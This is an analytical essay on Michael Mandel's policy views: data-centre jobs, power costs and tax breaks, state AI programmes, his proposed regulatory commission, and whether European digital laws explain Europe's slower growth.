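The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) has a conflict of interest in calling Amazon and Alphabet "heroes", since Amazon and Alphabet's subsidiary Google both fund it. The investment boom is also narrow. Based on the company figures in PPI's *Investment Heroes 2025* (2025), the four technology companies accounted for about $102 billion of the $118 billion increase, while investment by the other 21 companies grew by only about 7%. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, consider this kind of concentration the main danger of AI, because a few companies could capture the value that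 whole industries create and use it to gain political influence.

Mandel worries that the benefits of AI won't spread to small and medium-sized businesses, which have long invested too little in information technology and, he thinks, lack the resources to keep up with AI tools. In *An AI Innovation Toolbox for Governors*, he proposes five ways for states to address this and attract investment: tax incentives, better energy policy, partnerships with universities, worker training and AI extension programmes. The tax and energy proposals mainly concern data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, and are the most controversial part of his programme.

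### Do data centres bring jobs?

Mandel cites a 2024 estimate by Virginia's legislative auditors that data centres provided about 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of output a year in the state. Such estimates usually apply multipliers to an industry's spending. Hicks explains in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that these models assume every job at a data centre is an additional job for the region, even if the worker left another local employer to take it. When he compared Texas counties before and after data centres opened, he found no statistically clear net gain in information-sector jobs, but about 195 more jobs in non-residential construction for each opening.

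National studies disagree about how data centres affect local jobs and wages. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that employment in the host county rose by about 3.5% and wages by 5%. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright at first found a similar 4–5% rise in employment, which Wachtel reported in The Atlantic in June 2026, in *The Data-Center Panic Is Overblown*. They have since expanded their sample, and Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* now puts the gain in a typical county at 100 to 200 jobs, with no effect on wages and a 2–5% rise in home prices. Bahar and Wright compared places that got a data centre with places where companies announced one and then cancelled it. This is a good comparison because counties that attract data centres were already growing faster than others.

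Mandel told Wachtel that the job gains would probably increase. Companies that need almost instant answers from AI, for autonomous vehicles, for example, may want to be near the computers because data takes less time to travel. Some businesses may do this, but Bahar and Wright's estimate covers the first decade of operation, so it is hard to argue that large clusters have normally formed around data centres.

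### Who pays for the power?

Data centres also use a lot of electricity. On the PJM grid, which serves 65 million people in 13 states, the cost of securing power supplies rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. According to Brookings, data centres caused nearly two-thirds of the increase. Wachtel points out that electricity prices have risen faster in New Jersey and Maryland than in Virginia, which has far more data centres. This is weak evidence that data centres don't raise prices, because all three states belong to PJM and data centres in one can raise costs in the others.

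Mandel blames an electricity industry that had become used to not growing. American utilities generated only 8% more electricity in 2024 than in 2004, while the economy grew by about 50%. He wants states to approve power plants and transmission lines faster, and to encourage data centres to use less power when demand is highest.

He also points out that the market handles uncertainty about how many of the planned data centres companies will build badly. If a utility expands for one that never opens, other customers have to pay for the unused capacity. Utilities therefore hold back, which leads to shortages and higher prices. Mandel would make large customers commit to buying capacity for many years and put up collateral, as Indiana regulators required in February 2025 under an agreement with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This would place much of the risk on the companies that create it, and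 it is one of his strongest proposals.

### Are the tax breaks worth it?

His case for tax incentives is weaker. Thirty-eight states exempt data centres from some sales tax, and Mandel compares this to the exemption that most states give factories for machinery. He argues that a state without the data centre exemption would get less investment. But Bahar and Wright found that incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment in counties with the largest type of data centre, which companies such as Google and Amazon build for their own use. Those companies choose sites based on power, land and fibre-optic connections. Incentives matter more for data centres whose owners rent space to other firms, but these data centres create the fewest jobs.

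The breaks have also become very expensive. Levy (2026) reported in *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* that Ohio had expected its exemption to cost $136 million in fiscal year 2025. The state put the cost for 2025 at nearly $1.6 billion, and Governor Mike DeWine stopped granting it to new applicants in May 2026. Illinois paused its own incentives soon afterwards. In *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026), Bloomberg Tax counted about two dozen states considering cuts to theirs.

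The best economic argument for data centres may be that governments can tax them. In Loudoun County, Virginia, they occupy about 3% of the land and provide almost half of property-tax revenue, a projected $1.3 billion in 2026. The county has used the money for schools and fire stations while reducing its tax rate. Few places will build on that scale, but the example is a better argument for hosting data centres than for exempting them from tax.

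### Helping workers and small firms

Mandel's remaining proposals fit his argument better, because they would help people and businesses that have not benefited from the investment boom. His example for universities is New York's Empire AI, a research consortium to which the state committed $275 million over ten years and later another $90 million. His examples for training are Florida high schools that teach a four-course AI programme and a Georgia technical college that offers a certificate in robotic manufacturing near Macon, an area with some 15,000 factory jobs.

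AI extension programmes would advise small firms in industries such as farming, construction and manufacturing. Mandel models them on existing services for farmers and manufacturers. He cites a 2024 estimate that manufacturing extension programmes saved companies $2.6 billion, led to $5 billion of investment and created or preserved 108,000 jobs. Those figures rely on reports from client companies, some of which would have invested anyway. Still, a small manufacturer may not know which AI tools are worth buying, and advice is cheap compared with Ohio's tax break.

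### What Mandel wants to learn from China

*What America's Governors and Mayors Can Learn from China's Local-Facing Investment Strategy* (Mandel, 2026) extends the argument for public investment. Mandel found that investment by American state and local governments rose by only 15% after inflation between 2005 and 2025, while the economy grew by 49%. These governments would have needed to spend another $110 billion in 2025 to restore net investment to its 2005 share of the economy. However, most of their investment goes into structures such as roads and schools, so the shortfall is not in itself a reason to spend more on AI.

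Local governments in China spent 844 billion yuan on science and technology in 2024, about twice as much as the central government. They buy shares in companies, build industrial parks and subsidise research. The city of Hefei put about $25 billion into struggling businesses over a decade, including the electric-car maker Nio. By one estimate, this attracted $96 billion of further investment and produced about $9 billion in tax revenue. Mandel thinks competition between Chinese cities works like venture capital in the United States, funding many risky ideas at once when nobody can tell which will succeed.

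Mandel acknowledges that Chinese local governments and their financing companies owe the equivalent of 84% of the country's annual output, compared with less than 12% for American states and cities. Many of the Chinese borrowers are close to insolvency. They have paid for duplicate projects, and almost a third of China's industrial firms operate at a loss. He therefore tells American governors to invest more while keeping their borrowing under control.

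Mandel's figure for Chinese support is too high, though. He says that local governments borrowed 16 trillion yuan, or about $2 trillion, over 2024 and 2025, and that if half went to industry, subsidies would be $1 trillion a year. Half of $2 trillion over two years is about $500 billion a year. Some of that money would also be loans or shares that governments may recover.

It may also be difficult to copy what Mandel admires in the system without copying what he criticises. He describes Chinese local investment as a "stampede" to add capacity without immediate concern for profit or debt, and that lack of concern explains both the speed and the waste. American states already compete similarly for data centres. When Ohio paused its tax break, business groups and unions warned that the investment would go to other states.

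## What rules does Mandel want for AI, and is he right about Europe?

Mandel worried about the number of rules companies face long before he wrote about AI. In *Regulatory Improvement Commission* (2013), Mandel and Diana Carew, then an economist at PPI, argued that rules together can hold back innovation even when each one is worth having. They called the build-up of rules "regulatory accumulation" and noted that the federal code had grown from 71,224 pages in 1975 to 169,301 in 2011.

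American agencies generally estimate the costs and benefits of a major new rule before they adopt it, but they consider each rule on its own. Mandel and Carew thought that this misses three sorts of cost:

- Many small obstacles can add up, like pebbles that eventually dam a stream. The maker of a health app may have to comply with privacy law, get approval from the drug and device regulator, meet rules for wireless equipment and persuade public insurers to pay. Each requirement has a purpose, but together they may put a developer off starting.
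- Rules can pull in different directions. Safety standards favour heavier cars and fuel standards favour lighter ones, so a car that meets both costs more to design.
- Managers have limited time. If they spend it on compliance, they have less for new products, and they may follow the rules that inspectors are most likely to enforce rather than the most important ones.

Their example is two rules that each cost $10 million. If following both at once costs another $10 million, the true total is $30 million, but the official method gives $20 million. These numbers are invented, and they didn't measure the extra cost for any real set of rules.

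Official figures give some idea of how large it would have to be. The White House budget office put the yearly benefits of major rules from the decade to September 2011 at $141–700 billion and their yearly costs at $43–67 billion. Raising the highest cost estimate by half, as in the example, gives about $101 billion, still well below the lowest benefit estimate. However, the official costs leave out products that companies never develop. This loss worries Mandel most, and he and Carew admitted that it is hard to quantify.

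### A commission to remove old rules

Every president since Jimmy Carter has told agencies to review their existing rules. In *Toward a 21st Century Regulatory System*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Mandel (2015) explained why the results were disappointing. Agencies tend to defend their past decisions, and Congress requires many of the rules anyway. Repealing a rule takes as long as making one. Measuring what an old rule has achieved is also expensive, because somebody has to estimate what would have happened without it. And agencies still examine rules one at a time, so they miss their cumulative effect.

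Mandel and Carew therefore proposed a temporary Regulatory Improvement Commission. The president would choose its eight members, six of them in consultation with the leaders of both parties in Congress. The public would have 60 days to nominate rules. Within 12 to 18 months the commission would send Congress a package of 15 to 20 repeals or changes, which Congress would accept or reject without amending it. The president would then have to sign the package, and the commission would dissolve.

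Mandel and Carew took the design from the commissions that chose which military bases to close. Those commissions' lists could take effect unless Congress rejected them, but Mandel and Carew wanted every package to require Congress's approval. To reassure Democrats, they also suggested leaving environmental rules out of the first round.

The size of the package doesn't fit the theory well. If thousands of pebbles block a stream, taking out 20 won't do much. Mandel told the Senate that the commission was about "small steps to build trust", and he and Carew hoped one success would lead to further rounds.

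Congress never created the commission. Senators Angus King, an independent, and Roy Blunt, a Republican, introduced the Regulatory Improvement Act in 2013. It died after a hearing in March 2014, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*, and LegiScan's *US SB708* shows that a second Senate version died after a hearing in April 2016. The 2015 House bill had nine Democratic and seven Republican co-sponsors, but ProPublica's *H.R.1407* records no action after its referral to committee. ProPublica's *Bills Similar to H.R.1407 in Other Congresses* also records no action after referral for the House versions of 2014, 2017, 2019 and 2022. In 2024 Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, proposed the commission in an amendment to another bill.

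*Regulatory Improvement Act of 2015* (2015), from Senator Angus King's office, lists endorsements of the bill from the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers. But House Republicans preferred the SCRUB Act, which would have told a commission to cut regulatory costs by 15% and made agencies offset the cost of each new rule by removing old ones. The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) urged progressives to oppose the SCRUB Act. In *PPI to Congress* (2016), it called the 15% target arbitrary and objected that the offsets took no account of the benefits of new rules. Mandel had also told the Senate that "advocating deregulation per se is rarely the right answer", so it would be wrong to group him with people who want fewer rules for their own sake.

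### Would the commission have worked?

Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, doubted that the commission model used to close military bases would suit regulation. His article *An Independent Commission Should Suggest, Not Determine, Rule Rescissions* (The Regulatory Review, 2014) argued that politicians agreed bases had to close and disagreed only about which ones, whereas choosing which rules to drop constantly requires policy decisions. Commission members would also be appointed before anyone knew which subjects they would cover, so they would probably know less than the agencies. Levin preferred specialist panels that would each study one field and advise the agency responsible for it.

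Mandel and Carew answered much of the worry about accountability in The Regulatory Review's *A Politically and Technically Feasible Approach for Handling Regulatory Accumulation* (2014). They would borrow most of the commission's staff from federal agencies. Congress would get "two bites" at the decision, because it could exclude sensitive subjects when it set up the commission and vote down the package at the end. But a single vote on 20 unrelated changes is a poor way to examine any one of them.

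Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued in *The Real “Tsunami” in Federal Regulatory Policy* (The Regulatory Review, 2014) that agencies already had too many reviews to carry out, and that more would take staff away from protecting the public. She cited a study of 38 reviews by the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies, all of which found the rule was still needed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the agencies were reviewing their own rules, which Mandel complains they tend to defend.

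Steinzor was then president of the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that supports stronger regulation. Its letter to the Senate, *House and Senate OIRA Oversight Hearings* (2015), made the better objection that the bills focused much more on cutting costs than on improving safety. Mandel and Carew had listed public health and environmental protection among the commission's possible goals. But the goals in King's summary of the 2015 bill were growth, innovation, competitiveness and lower compliance costs.

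The evidence most awkward for Mandel came from Public Citizen, a consumer group. Its researchers looked at comments that companies and trade associations had sent to the Obama administration's review of old rules, and found that very few asked for the repeal of a specific rule. When Lincoln, the group's research director, asked Mandel for his own list, he didn't have one. Lincoln reported in The Hill's *Streamline the rules-making process* that Mandel replied it was "a pipe dream" to expect more than a handful of repeals that everybody would accept on technical grounds.

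Mandel's reply is consistent with his theory that the trouble comes from rules that are individually defensible. But it undermines the public argument of the bill's sponsors that the commission would clear away outdated and duplicative rules. If few rules are plainly useless, the commission would have to remove useful ones to promote innovation. Mandel offers no method for deciding which benefits to give up, so Levin was right that the choices would be political.

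### What Mandel says about AI rules

Mandel has said much less about AI rules than about regulation in general. In his October 2025 report for governors, he wrote that "some form of regulation of AI is needed" and that it was an open question whether federal or state oversight was more appropriate. He warned that states that lean too heavily on regulation could miss the growth AI can bring. He again called some AI regulation appropriate in *Misguided Tech Legislation is Still a Bad Idea* (January 2026). "Light-touch" is a fair description, but he doesn't use the phrase in either piece. He also doesn't say which uses of AI need rules or what the rules should require.

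As evidence that states are regulating AI too heavily, Mandel cites the more than 600 AI bills that legislators introduced in 2024 and about as many in the first half of 2025, almost all of them meant to restrict or monitor AI. But most bills never become law, as the history of his own commission shows.

Mandel's argument about regulatory accumulation would seem to favour one national law over fifty state laws, though he has not drawn that conclusion. PPI went further in a 2025 report, which called for a three-year moratorium on state AI rules. Andrew Fung, a frequent co-author of Mandel's, wrote the report, so it isn't evidence of Mandel's own view.

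Mandel recommends one regulatory tool to governors, a sandbox, which Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, proposed in a 2025 bill. A company could test a new product for a limited time under lighter licensing and other legal requirements. The idea fits Mandel's theory because it lets a small firm find out whether a product works before paying for full compliance. Sandboxes are best suited to products whose failures are small and easy to reverse.

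Mandel is much firmer about competition law. His January 2026 article attacked the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill that would stop the largest online platforms from favouring their own products. The companies it would restrict include Amazon and Google, which fund PPI. He pointed to Europe as evidence that such laws do no good.

### Does Europe prove his point?

This argument is mainly about three European Union laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the largest platforms treat their customers and competitors. The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk.

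Mandel has criticised the DMA directly, but has said little about the GDPR or the AI Act. In 2014 he told Bloomberg that a "European Internet" would hurt Europeans more than almost anyone (reproduced in Progressive Policy Institute's *Bloomberg*, 2014). He was objecting to demands to keep data within Europe, which followed the disclosures about American surveillance, and the EU did not adopt the GDPR until two years later. Neither his January 2026 article nor his March 2026 interview with PYMNTS names the GDPR or the AI Act.

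In the January article, Mandel called the DMA a type of "natural experiment", because Europe passed its law and the United States did not. He reported that the American information and technology sector had grown 7.5% a year over the previous two years, while the EU's information and communication sector was growing about 1%. Only six of the top 50 AI start-ups were European. He saw no sign of benefit from the DMA.

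A natural experiment needs two groups that were on similar paths until something changed for one of them, but American technology companies were far ahead of European ones long before the DMA. Its main duties began to apply only in March 2024, first to five American firms and China's ByteDance. Rules for Google and Apple seem unlikely to have held back European software companies, some of which the law was supposed to help. Mandel's figures are, however, evidence against the expectation that the DMA would produce a quick European boom.

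*Can Japan’s Approach to Platform Regulation Inform the EU’s DMA Review?* (Fung and Mandel, 2026) uses a closer comparison, Japan's law on competition in mobile software. But that law took full effect only in December 2025, so there has been little time to observe its results.

Mandel made his broadest claim in the March interview, when he told PYMNTS there was "no sign in the data" that multiple layers of regulation had accelerated European productivity growth. This is a reasonable reply to officials who promised that regulation would do so, but it doesn't show that regulation slowed growth. If a country's productivity grows by 1% a year both before and after a new law, the law may have had no effect, it may have raised growth while expensive energy lowered it, or it may have slowed growth while something else made up the difference. And Europe passed the GDPR mainly to protect privacy,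 which productivity figures don't measure.

Europe has fallen behind. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *Mind the Gap* that output per hour rose by 88% in the United States between 1995 and 2025, compared with 30% in the countries that use the euro, or about 2.1% a year against 0.9%. They note that earlier research linked the gap to America's faster adoption of computers and software. But 23 of those 30 years had passed before the GDPR took effect, so the recent digital laws cannot have caused most of the gap, though older rules, such as those on hiring and firing, might have.

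The AI Act can explain even less. Its bans on a few uses of AI began to apply in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed that August. The heaviest requirements, for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, were not due to apply until August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Some companies may have held back because they expected the rules, but most of the law's effects could not have appeared in the data Mandel was discussing.

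### The case against European rules

The evidence of harm is strongest for the GDPR. Silicon Continent, a blog about the European economy, summarises several studies. Two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than American ones and did 15% less computing. The number of new apps entering Google's store halved, and venture capital deals fell by 26% relative to the United States. Large companies with their own data gained market share because small ones found it harder to comply. Losing apps that depended on collecting personal data without permission may not matter much, but the fall in investment is harder to dismiss.

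Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed the research and concluded that the GDPR has on balance had a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe, though it has had positive effects too. They also found that economists had studied the question surprisingly little and that some of the better-known papers had serious flaws. In *Is GDPR Working?*, a survey by the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center, a panel of European economists leaned towards the view that the law had slowed innovation and growth, and was unsure whether it had protected consumers. So the best evidence for Mandel's view of Europe concerns a law he has hardly discussed.

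The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank that favours open markets, makes the wider case in *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*. It argues that regulation has become a key reason Europeans use less digital technology and so gain less productivity. It points out that the EU has nearly 100 laws on technology, but a count of laws, like a count of pages, doesn't measure the burden. The same report names insufficient investment as the chief reason Europe's technology sector is smaller than America's.

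A paper from the London School of Economics attributes only about 2% of the gap in research intensity between the EU and the United States to the strictness of regulation. Research intensity is the share of output that goes to research and development. ECIPE could be right about adoption even if the 2% figure is correct, since a bakery can use AI without employing a scientist. But if rules were the main reason for Europe's technological lag, they would probably explain more of the research gap too.

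The economist Paul Krugman doubts that Europe is in decline. His comparison of computers with haircuts implies that a country that makes more technology will record faster productivity growth even if its hairdressers, builders and shops do no better than anyone else's. The gap Mandel describes between digital and physical industries supports this point, because it exists within the United States, where European law can't explain it.

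Other institutions treat regulation as one of several problems. The IMF, in *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025), warned that rigid rules could keep Europe from making even moderate gains from AI, but it also wanted affordable electricity for data centres and better-connected energy markets. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* finds that the barriers to competitiveness go beyond regulation and exist at every stage of producing AI. Mandel is probably right that European regulation has done some economic harm, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for Europe's slow growth.

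### What about rules that don't exist yet?

Mandel's American critics think too little regulation is the bigger danger. When King and Blunt introduced their bill, Narang (2013) responded for Public Citizen in *King-Blunt Bill on Regulations Would Give Big Industries Yet Another Tool* that a commission should also look for gaps in the rules. Narang pointed to a fertiliser plant in Texas that had exploded a few months earlier, killing 15 people.

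Lincoln gave figures on regulatory delay in his article for The Hill. Updating the crane safety rule in 2000 rather than 2010 would have saved an estimated 220 lives, according to the workplace safety agency's own analysis. Public Citizen also looked at 160 rules with deadlines set by Congress and found that agencies had missed the deadline for 78% of them. Lincoln blamed repeated analyses and rounds of comment. He too thought that requirements had accumulated, but he meant the ones agencies face when they write rules.

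This criticism applies especially to AI, where most of the argument is about rules that governments have not yet written. The commission would be little help, because the 2015 bill let it consider only rules at least ten years old. It could not have reviewed an AI rule written in 2026 until 2036, and it had no power to propose protections where none existed. A review of old rules also would not address the concentration of power that worries Schneier and Sanders.

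Mandel has also said little about the most serious dangers. His report for governors, his January 2026 article and his PYMNTS interview don't discuss severe misuse, such as using AI to help make biological weapons, or loss of control, in which people can no longer stop an AI system that is doing harm. He may have discussed them elsewhere. These risks are hard to fit into his approach because he judges policies largely by growth and productivity, neither of which reflects a disaster that hasn't happened. But his theory gives no reason to oppose a few well-chosen rules against such dangers, since he compares regulations to pebbles in a stream and told the Senate that "one or two or even ten pebbles" make no obvious difference to it.
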